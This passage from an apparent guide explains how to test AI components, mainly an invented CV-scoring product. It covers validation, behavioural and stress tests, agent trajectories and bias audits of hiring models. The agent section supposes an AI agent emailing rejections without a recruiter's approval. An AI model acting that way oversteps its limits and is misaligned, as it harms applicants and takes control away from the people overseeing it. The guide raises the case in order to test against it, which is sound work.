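Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it is clearly better than the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new model's AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same systems. Epic's own figures for the new model were 0.83 to 0.86. All four systems had first adjusted the new model to their own past patients, so the study cannot show how it performs without this adjustment. The study also excluded patients who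 developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Even with the better model, most alerts were false. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts, even though the AUC was respectable at both Michigan and Emory.

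The job-scoring product could have the same problem because it also depends on a cut-off. A score of 70 might separate good from poor applicants at an insurance company but exclude most of the good ones at a warehouse. The developer should set aside all the applications from several employers during development, then check both the ranking and the cut-off at each employer. Many developers skip this step. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of hospital models, found that over two thirds of studies had no external validation. In studies that compared internal and external results, the AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on the external data.

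### Results by type of input

A model's mistakes cluster in particular types of input, so testers should also break the results down by type. Suppose the model judges 1,800 of 2,000 test applications correctly, which is 90%. If 100 of the applicants are changing careers and the model is right about only 60 of them, its accuracy is 60% for that group and about 92% for everyone else. Someone who looked only at the total would miss this difference.

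A model's failures can cluster in a very narrow set of inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took simple maths questions and made about 100,000 versions of each by varying the names and numbers. In a question about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes came from versions where the fraction was 2/7, and the model almost never failed on the others.

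The developer should start with the types of input it can name, such as long CVs, career breaks, foreign qualifications and each kind of job. (Comparisons between demographic groups need their own methods, which the next section covers.) Software can then look for groups that nobody thought of. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, describe one way to do it:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each test case requires.
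2. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar numbers.
3. Ordinary clustering software sorts the cases into groups, then splits each group into smaller ones until every case stands alone.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the ones beneath it.

The program then works down from the largest group, using a statistical test to check whether the model's accuracy on each group is below a chosen level. It reports a group only if the model is also weak on all its reasonably large subgroups. Without this rule, it might report "algebra" when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. On one maths benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of geometry questions that needed trigonometry.

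To reduce human work, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, had software choose which errors a person should label. On several groups of misjudged toxic comments, the method needed only 2–10% of the labels to do about as well. *ProbeLLM* (2026) goes beyond the existing test set by generating new questions as it runs, and it searches for recurring patterns of failure.

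Some of the groups reported as weak may be false alarms. If a program checks 100 groups on which the component is doing fine, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it will report about five of them. People also misread the results. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) showed users groups of images on which a model was supposed to do badly. Users could often describe what the images had in common, but the model did not necessarily fail on other images that fitted the description, and different users described the same group differently. So if the software reports a group that looks like "applicants with career breaks", the team should test the component on new CVs with career breaks before rewriting the prompt.

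### Behavioural tests

Both kinds of test so far need someone to supply the right answers. *Behavioural tests* mostly avoid this by checking how the output responds when the input changes. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced the standard version, called CheckList, for models that process language. It has three types of test:

- An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the answer alone. Replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline should not make the complaint more or less positive.
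- A *directional test* makes a change that should move the answer a known way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding "You are lame" to the complaint should not make it more positive.
- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple cases with obvious answers to check a basic skill, such as understanding "not".

Templates let a tester create many tests with little effort. The tester writes one sentence with gaps and lists the words that can fill each gap, and software produces every combination. Ribeiro and colleagues used templates to test commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Each of the three misjudged sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" at least 90% of the time. Changing place names altered up to 20.8% of the models' answers. In a trial with practitioners, those who used the researchers' testing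 tool, CheckList, wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

Language models are much better now, but the method still finds faults in them. Software engineers call the first two types *metamorphic tests*. Terragni's group collected 191 rules for such tests from earlier research, programmed 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since replaced. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for some rules.

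When people checked 937 of those failures, only about 62% were real and the rest were false alarms. If the sample was typical, the true average failure rate was nearer 11%. A false alarm can occur when, for instance, rewording a sentence changes its meaning or two different answers are both acceptable. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the full account of the study, calls false alarms a major unsolved problem.

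The job-scoring developer could begin with these three tests:

| Type | What the tester does | Pass mark for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Gives the same jobs, dates and qualifications in a different order and wording | Average score moves by no more than 5 points |
| Directional | Deletes a qualification that the job description requires | Average score does not rise |
| Minimum functionality | Writes pairs of short CVs for a driving job, identical except that one licence is current and the other has expired | The CV with the current licence scores higher |

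Scores can vary randomly between runs, so the tester should run each version several times and compare the averages. The tester should also do two sets of runs on the unchanged CV to see how much its average varies by chance. All three tests are necessary, because a model that gave every candidate a score of 50 would pass the first two.

The first test is likely to reveal problems. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote applicant profiles at known levels of competence and presented each one in several ways. An automatic check removed any version that had changed the evidence, since such changes are the main source of false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the six model set-ups at picking the stronger candidate, but it still reversed 29.6% of its choices between two applicants when only the presentation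 changed. Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. These are small models, and a large commercial one may well be more consistent, but the only way to know for a particular model and prompt is to run the test.

Castleman examined the same ability as the other two tests and found that many models did not consistently choose the better-qualified of two candidates. They also often failed to abstain when the two were equally qualified. This second failure matters in a product that ranks everyone, because a recruiter who reads only the top ten will miss the eleventh candidate, who may be just as qualified as the tenth.

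### Stress tests and underspecification

Models are least reliable on inputs unlike their training data. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose camera recognises adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists, because the training pictures contained neither. A *stress test* deliberately feeds the component such unfamiliar inputs.

It is hard to know which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model, because the supplier rarely publishes the training data. The developer can still look for inputs missing from its own test set. For the job-scoring product, these might include a CV half in English and half in Polish, a 40-page academic CV, a page of garbled text from a bad scan, an empty file, and a job title that did not exist when the supplier trained the model.

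Often the component should return no score for such an input. A component that returns 35 for an empty file has failed, even though 35 is a valid score. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests detecting unusual inputs before they reach the model and switching to a safer fallback, as a train might slow down when its camera image is too dark. The job-scoring product could send those applications straight to a recruiter. Testers then have to count how many unusual inputs the check lets through and how many ordinary ones it holds back.

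Stress tests also help with a problem called *underspecification*. Many different models usually fit the training data about equally well, and a test set from the same source cannot distinguish them, even though they can behave quite differently once the inputs change.

Suppose the developer is choosing between two models that each agree with recruiters on 90% of test applications. One scores applicants higher for relevant experience, and the other for having worked at well-known companies. Most applicants from well-known companies in the test data also had relevant experience, so the test doesn't distinguish the two models. Then a regional haulage firm buys the product. Its best applicants have all worked for small, little-known firms, so the second model would probably score them too low. Equal test scores don't show that the models agree with each other. If each is wrong about 10% of applications,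 those could be the same applications or entirely different ones, so the share where only one model is right could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

Kim and colleagues found something similar at much higher accuracy. On one of their maths questions, two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%. Over a million applications, that would mean 254 mistakes for one and 614 for the other. A test on which all the models score nearly full marks is therefore a poor way to choose between them. The result does not show how far models trained on identical data can diverge, because the models came from different companies.

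To choose between two shortlisted models, the developer can run both on the stress tests and on data from new employers. It can also have recruiters read the applications on which the models disagree most, without telling them which model gave which score. Reading twenty or thirty of these applications will usually show more about which model is better than reading another thousand on which the models agree.

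### Components that act through tools

Some components take actions as well as returning an answer. Suppose the next version of the job-scoring product is an agent that looks up professional licences in a public register, updates the employer's database and drafts emails to applicants. It might produce an excellent shortlist but send rejections to everyone else before the recruiter has seen the list, and a test that examined only the shortlist would not detect this.

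Huo and colleagues therefore argue for testing the *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs. Trajectories can run past 40 steps, and a wrong decision at step 7 may not cause visible trouble until step 50. Even leading models are poor at identifying afterwards which step caused the failure, so it helps to have checks along the way.

The checks should specify what the agent must do and must never do, without prescribing every step. Here, the agent must consult the register before it marks a licence as valid, and must never send an email without a recruiter's approval. A test that required one exact sequence would fail an agent that looked up the licences in a different but sensible order. OpenAI's audit found the same fault in 35.5% of the programming problems it examined, where the tests required details that a correct solution did not need.

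The developer should run the agent in an isolated copy of the real environment, with realistic records, a copy of the register and an email system that delivers nothing. After each run, testers compare the database with its earlier state to find every record the agent changed, including those it had no reason to touch. They can also cause faults in the copy, such as making the register time out, to see whether the agent reports the problem or assumes that the licence is valid. Such tests are rare. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar qualities.

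Agents vary between runs more than single answers do, because each step can go differently. An agent that completes a task correctly 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so five successes are weak evidence that it is reliable. Huo and colleagues recommend stating the pass mark as a rate over many runs. They also want the developer to decide before release which actions need a person's approval and how to undo the ones that don't.

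### Bought-in components

According to Wong and colleagues, hospitals commonly install sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. The developer of a job-scoring product would make the same mistake if it took the supplier's figures on trust. Those figures are still worth having, and these questions make them easier to interpret:

- Where did the test cases come from, and who decided what the right answers were?
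- Which public test sets might be in the training data, and what does the model score without the leaked items?
- On what kinds of input does the model do worst?
- What is the exact name of this version, when will it retire, and how much notice will customers get of changes?
- Does the supplier keep or train on what customers send?

Asking the first question would have uncovered the problem with Epic's figures. A supplier may decline to answer some of the other questions, particularly those about training data, and the developer then has to rely more on its own tests.

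Wherever the supplier allows it, the developer should request a specific dated release instead of whatever is newest. It should record the model's name with the prompt, the temperature and the other settings. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, so it is also worth sending the same 50 applications every day and investigating if the scores shift by more than their usual variation.

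When the model or the prompt changes, the developer reruns all the component tests. Terragni recommends metamorphic tests for this, because they need no new labels and a rise in the failure rate is easy to see. For tests with known answers, the developer should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version was right about 1,800 of 2,000 applications and the new one is right about 1,780. Accuracy has fallen by only one percentage point, but the new version may have got 60 applications wrong that the old one got right, and 40 right that the old one got wrong. If these 100 changes were pure chance, the gap between 60 and 40 would usually be less than twice the square root of 100, or 20. The actual gap is exactly 20, which is borderline, and someone should read the 60 new mistakes to see whether they have anything in common.

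Deciding what to do about such a result is easier if the developer agreed on the rules beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a formal arrangement for this called a *predetermined change control plan*. Normally a manufacturer has to submit a significant change to a device for a new review, which suits AI badly because models change so often. Under a law passed in late 2022, the FDA can approve a plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks they could bring. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

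The job-scoring developer has no such regulator, but it can write the same kind of plan for itself and show it to employers. The plan might cover a move to the next version of the same supplier's model. The new version would have to meet every existing pass mark and do no worse than the old one on any of the named types of application. The developer would not switch versions in the middle of a vacancy, and would keep the old version available for a month in case of trouble. The plan could not cover a change that the supplier makes without notice, or an employer's decision to start using the scores for promotions. It also has to allow for the old version's retirement date, because a developer that starts testing the replacement only two weeks before then will have to switch whatever the results.

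## Testing for unequal treatment of groups

In the job-scoring developer's hazard table, H2 covers equally qualified applicants who get different scores because of their sex, age or ethnicity. Two kinds of test address it. One compares outcomes across groups of applicants. The other changes a single detail in a CV, such as the name, and checks whether the score changes. A product can pass one and fail the other. For example, a model that ignores names could still advance fewer older people because it gives no credit for qualifications that schools stopped awarding in the 1980s.

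### Choosing the groups

The groups to compare depend on the product. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of skin cancer detectors that work better on lighter skin and speech recognition that makes more mistakes with African American Vernacular English. A tester would compare results across skin tones for the detector and across dialects for speech recognition. For hiring software, the developer can start with the characteristics protected by discrimination law in the places where it sells the product, including age and disability. It can then add groups that the hazards on its own list could affect, such as applicants with foreign qualifications.

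Combinations matter because opposite effects can cancel out. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size, and the figures show the share of each that the product advances:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Women | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Both sexes | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Older women advance only two thirds as often as younger women or older men, even though tests by sex alone and by age alone show no difference.

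Combining two sexes, six ethnic categories and three age bands produces 36 groups, many of them small. With that many comparisons, some false alarms are likely, so it is better to choose a few important combinations in advance and retest any surprising result among the others.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who advance. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 10% of group A and 8% of group B advance, group B's impact ratio is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80.

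Under the US *four-fifths guideline*, a selection method may be discriminating and deserves a closer look if one group's selection rate is less than 0.80 times that of the group with the highest rate. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's law on hiring software, describes the guideline as a rule of thumb that employers and developers still have strong reasons to meet.

The ratio is less informative when most people advance. If 95% of group A and 85% of group B advance, the ratio is 0.89, which looks acceptable even though group B's rejection rate is three times as high.

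The guideline lost most of its official support in 2026. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978 (NT Lakis). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026). The Justice Department said the Uniform Guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent.

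On 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* adds that Title VII still includes liability for disparate impact, or unequal results without intent to discriminate. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had projected in its published plans that the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

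The job-scoring developer should still calculate the ratio, because New York City requires it for many hiring tools and California courts may consider whether a company tested for bias. But 0.80 was always a weak pass mark, and is weaker now that the agency behind it has dropped it.

### How many applicants a comparison needs

Suppose 200 people from each group apply, and 20 from group A and 16 from group B advance. The difference is 2 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

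√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 0.029

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.6 points. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 7.6 points in favour of group A to 3.6 points in favour of group B, so the test can't show which group, if either, the product favours. The impact ratio is equally unreliable. If the product truly advanced 9% of both groups, nearly half of tests this size would still produce a ratio below 0.80.

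To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 8%, the developer needs this many applicants in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. One vacancy rarely attracts 6,400 people, so the developer has to combine vacancies, which can create a gap that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose 5% of applicants of each sex advance for an office job, and 20% of each sex advance for a warehouse job. If 800 women and 200 men apply for the office job, and 200 women and 800 men apply for the warehouse job, then 8% of the women and 17% of the men advance overall. The impact ratio is 0.47, although men and women advanced at the same rate within each vacancy. The developer should compare groups within each vacancy, then average the differences.

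In large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 10% and 9.7% differ significantly, though the impact ratio is 0.97. The developer therefore has to decide before testing how large a difference it will accept, and pass the product only if the whole margin of error falls within that limit. A test of 200 applicants that found "no significant difference" would not meet this standard, because its margin of error would be too wide.

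### When nobody has recorded the groups

Many employers don't know their applicants' ethnicity or disability status. They can ask, but some people will decline, and the missing data can change a test's result. In published New York audits, the share of applicants with no recorded group has ranged from under 3% to over half.

Suppose 300 of 3,000 known members of group A advance, and 270 of 3,000 known members of group B do. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.90. Another 2,000 applicants did not state their group, and 100 of them advance. If all 2,000 belonged to group B, its selection rate would be 370 / 5,000, or 7.4%, and the ratio would be 0.74. A developer can calculate such extremes for its own data and report them beside the main result.

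In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act sets the rules for collecting this information when it belongs to a special category of data, such as ethnicity, health or religion. Article 4a replaced Article 10(5) in July 2026. Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data protection law governs them.

Besides the rules on necessity and deletion, Article 4a requires developers to restrict re-use of the data, apply strong security measures such as replacing names with codes, and record why other data would not be enough. Developers also may not let any other party receive or access the data. The job-scoring developer must therefore keep ethnicity out of anything it sends to the supplier's model, and match ethnicity to the scores afterwards on its own computers.

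Read literally, the same condition would stop an employer from passing its applicants' ethnicity data to the developer. But Article 4a also allows deployers to process such data to detect bias, so the employer could run the comparison itself and send the developer only the totals. The article does not require deployers to do this.

Another option is to guess each applicant's group from their name or address, but wrong guesses make groups look more alike than they are. If groups A and B are the same size and the guess is right for 80% of each, true selection rates of 10% and 8% will appear as 9.6% and 8.4%. The measured impact ratio would be 0.88 instead of 0.80.

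Some tools can test for bias without group labels. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how one was used on an algorithm from the Dutch agency DUO. These tools typically sort people by their other characteristics and look for clusters with unusual results. Someone then has to find out who is in those clusters and whether there is a good reason for the results.

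### Error rates that cannot all match

Selection rates take no account of whether the right people advanced. If recruiters have judged which applicants are qualified, the developer can compare three more figures for each group:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of unqualified applicants who advance.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of qualified applicants who do not advance.
- *Precision* is the share of those who advance who are qualified.

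A product usually can't match on all three if the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of qualified applicants.

Suppose 2,000 people apply from each group. In group A half are qualified, and in group B 30% are. The product has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 1,000 | 600 |
| Qualified and advanced | 700 | 420 |
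| Everyone who advanced | 875 | 525 |
| Unqualified but advanced | 175 | 105 |
| All unqualified applicants | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 7.5% |

The first two measures fix the third. With b as the base rate:

False positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, a difference in b / (1 − b) makes the false positive rates differ. All three measures can match if the base rates are equal or if the product never advances an unqualified person, but these exceptions are of little practical use.

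Forcing the false positive rates to match creates a different disparity. If group B also had a false positive rate of 17.5%, the product would advance 245 of its unqualified applicants along with the 420 qualified ones, and precision in group B would fall to 63%. The selection rates in the original example also differ, at 43.75% and 26.25%, so the impact ratio is 0.60, well below four-fifths.

### Which measure to equalise

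Supporters of equal selection rates doubt the base rates. If group B looks less qualified because employers gave its members fewer chances, or because recruiters undervalue their experience, a product that selects according to the recorded difference will perpetuate it. Selection rates can also be compared without judging who is qualified, so a biased judge cannot distort the comparison. Opponents reply that equal rates can mean passing over better candidates because of their group, which is close to the Justice Department's objection to the EEOC's guidelines.

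Supporters of equal precision want a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. If recruiters find that 80% of the people sent to them from group A are qualified but only 63% from group B, they may start to discount everyone in group B. But precision doesn't account for the people who were rejected, so a product could have the same precision in both groups while rejecting far more qualified applicants from one of them.

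When false negative rates are equal across groups, qualified applicants have the same chance of being accepted whatever their group. Equal false positive rates matter more where a positive result hurts people, such as when software flags someone for a fraud investigation.

For the job-scoring product, the harm is a lost interview, so the false negative rate comes closest to measuring it. Measuring this rate takes a lot of work, because recruiters have to find the qualified people among those the product rejected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false negative rates of 30% and 35%, the developer needs about 1,370 qualified applicants in each group. If 30% of applicants are qualified, recruiters have to read about 4,600 applications per group, preferably without seeing the scores. The developer should make the false negative rate its main measure and report the others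 beside it, so that an employer who disagrees with that choice can see how the product performs on them.

If a hiring tool scores groups differently, the developer has to find out why and fix the cause, such as a prompt that rewards unbroken employment when the job doesn't require it. The developer can't set a separate cut-off for each group instead, because Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes.

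### Paired tests

A *paired test* is a form of invariance test that uses two applications identical except for one signal of group membership, usually the name. Economists have used the method on human employers for decades. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically White names got about 50% more replies than the same CVs with typically Black names.

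Pairing also reduces the number of tests needed. Both versions have the same qualifications, so most pairs get the same decision, and only pairs with different decisions contribute to the measured gap. Suppose the product advances only the man in 3% of pairs and only the woman in 1%. The gap is again 2 percentage points, but about 780 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 3,200 applicants in each group without pairing.

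The developer should use many names for each group, since a single name can also suggest age or social class. It should also score a version with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used nameless CVs as a control and found that some models marked named candidates down while others marked them up. One model scored an underqualified CV lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, which a comparison of men with women would not have shown.

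Details other than names can also signal an applicant's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests subtle cultural markers in CVs that have no names. Raghavan and colleagues (2020), cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), showed that groups can get unequal results even when the software never receives their protected characteristics. The job-scoring developer could vary a university, a sports club, a career break for childcare or the year of a first job. Changing the year needs care because it may also change the applicant's experience, so that the two versions are no longer equally qualified.

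### What audits of language models have found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the largest of the recent paired tests. The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and asked 14 models whether to call each invented candidate, yes or no. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, one with a typically Black name and the other with a typically White name. Thirteen models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed by sex.

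GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names. It chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The standard check for paired results, McNemar's test, uses only those two counts:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level, so chance can't explain the gap.

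None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after a correction for testing so many models. The largest gap was 3.01 points, from Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points:

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12, favouring White names | 1.92, favouring men |
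| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favouring Black names | 2.12, favouring women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, favouring Black names | 0.18, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None detected | None detected |

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the later stage of training that companies use partly to make models behave well, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That fits the OpenAI models, but the audit includes only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause. The prompt was also very bare, giving the employer, job title, location and date but no job description, and allowing only a one-word answer.

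Bias tests can give very different results when the prompts are more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and varied the amount of detail about the job. Using about 110 real CVs from information technology, they found almost no bias with simple prompts. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

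The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity on the companies' careers pages were responsible, but removing them from Meta's description made little difference. In one setting, asking the model to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but adding the top-10% instruction brought it back. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that passed for one employer will pass for another. These tests still mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks report that a larger study by An and colleagues, which included them, found gaps of only 1–2%.

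The preference for women also appears outside American settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found it in five models judging candidates for Japanese companies, even though Japanese corporate culture has historically been male-dominated. Telling the models to ignore gender did not reduce the effect in any of them, but removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of it.

Removing names is therefore a sensible first step for the job-scoring product, but not a complete fix. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college alumni group, models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. The researchers reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, by altering the parts of the models' internal activity that represent race and gender, but customers of a hosted model usually can't do this.

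These studies reached different results partly because they tested different models with different instructions. They give the developer good reason to expect names to have some effect, but they can't be used to predict its size or direction. The developer therefore has to run the paired test with its own release prompt, real job descriptions and several employers' settings, and check how often changing the name moves someone across the cut-off. Favouring a group that employers have historically rejected is still unequal treatment, and applicants who lose interviews because of it can also sue.

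### Written answers

Many hiring products also write a summary of each applicant for the recruiter. Two applicants can both score 74, but if one summary reads "led a team of twelve" and the other reads "worked well with colleagues", the recruiter may call only the first applicant.

Research on human writing suggests which differences in wording to look for. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), another study of matched CVs, cites work on academic references that compared the use of "agentic" words, such as "ambitious", and "communal" words, such as "helpful", to describe men and women. It also cites a 2026 conference paper on how language models' hiring decisions become unstable when summaries frame candidates differently according to their names.

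The job-scoring developer can generate summaries for both versions of each paired CV and compare them in three ways. Software can count agentic and communal words, expressions of doubt, and how many of the applicant's qualifications each summary mentions. Recruiters can read the two summaries with names and pronouns removed and choose the stronger candidate. If they choose the man's summary in 560 of 1,000 pairs, the difference is probably real, since chance alone would usually give between 469 and 531. Finally, the developer can train a simple program to predict the applicant's group from the edited summaries. If its predictions are better than chance on pairs not used in training, the summaries differ systematically, although the difference may be harmless.

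Reading the model's reasons for its decisions is much less useful than changing the name on a CV and comparing the decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a reviewer who read only that reasoning would have missed the problem.

### When the target itself is biased

Error-rate tests compare the product's output with a *target*, the outcome that counts as the right answer. If the target is biased, a biased product can pass.

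The standard example is a US health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in a 2019 study. Hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's treatment, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

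A developer who compared the predictions with actual costs would have seen little wrong, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A paired test that changed only the patient's race would have found no difference in scores, because race was not an input. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' actual illnesses.

The job-scoring product has the same weakness if "qualified" means "someone our recruiters would have interviewed". Suppose 100 younger and 100 older applicants could do the job well, but the recruiters would have interviewed all of the younger ones and only 60 of the older ones. The product advances 70% of those 'would-have-interviewed' applicants in each group and nobody else. Measured against the recruiters' judgments, its false negative rate is 30% for both groups. But it advances 70 of the younger applicants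 and 42 of the older ones, so the true rate for older applicants is 58%.

More data of the same kind won't reveal this. The developer needs a second target that is less likely to share the fault, such as a skills test, or a panel that reads CVs without names or dates and works from written criteria. Performance ratings after hiring can help, but the same managers may have written them, and the ratings cover only people who got the job. Raman and colleagues give medical costs as an example of a flawed measure that can lower the quality of care for a whole group. The tests in the next section cover how such effects grow once a product learns from its own decisions.

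### New York City's bias audit law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies when an automated tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the employer must:

- have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity
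- publish a summary of the results
- tell candidates that it uses the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses

The audit must also cover combinations of sex and ethnicity, but it need not cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The audit also does not assess whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job, and the NYCLU, a civil liberties group, criticises this omission.

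Few employers have visibly complied. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and outsiders can't check. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but they may not be representative of hiring software in general, since an employer with a bad result has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply. By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

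In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right agency. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DLA Piper, which advises employers to expect stricter enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

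The law applies to employers, not developers, but the job-scoring developer's customers in New York would need an audit because no one reads applications that score below the cut-off. The developer can help by keeping the data an auditor needs. It should not take a published ratio above 0.80 as proof that the product treats people equally. A model that advances 63% of candidates with one set of names and 60% with another has a ratio of 0.95, but a paired test would show that some people missed an interview only because of their name.

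### What the draft European standard covers

The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is more general than New York's law. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, it defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices such as the type of algorithm. Because it covers assessment data, a developer following it would have to consider whether the test answers are biased, as the medical costs were.

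The scope includes bias that is "unwanted" by the developer and the deployer according to their own specification of the system. The job-scoring developer can write that specification now, without waiting for the final text. For H2, it would name the groups and combinations, the main measure and the largest acceptable gap in each test. It might require that changing the name move no more than 1 application in 200 across the cut-off, beyond what repeated runs of the same CV produce, and that these moves favour no group.

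## Testing whether the product strengthens existing prejudice

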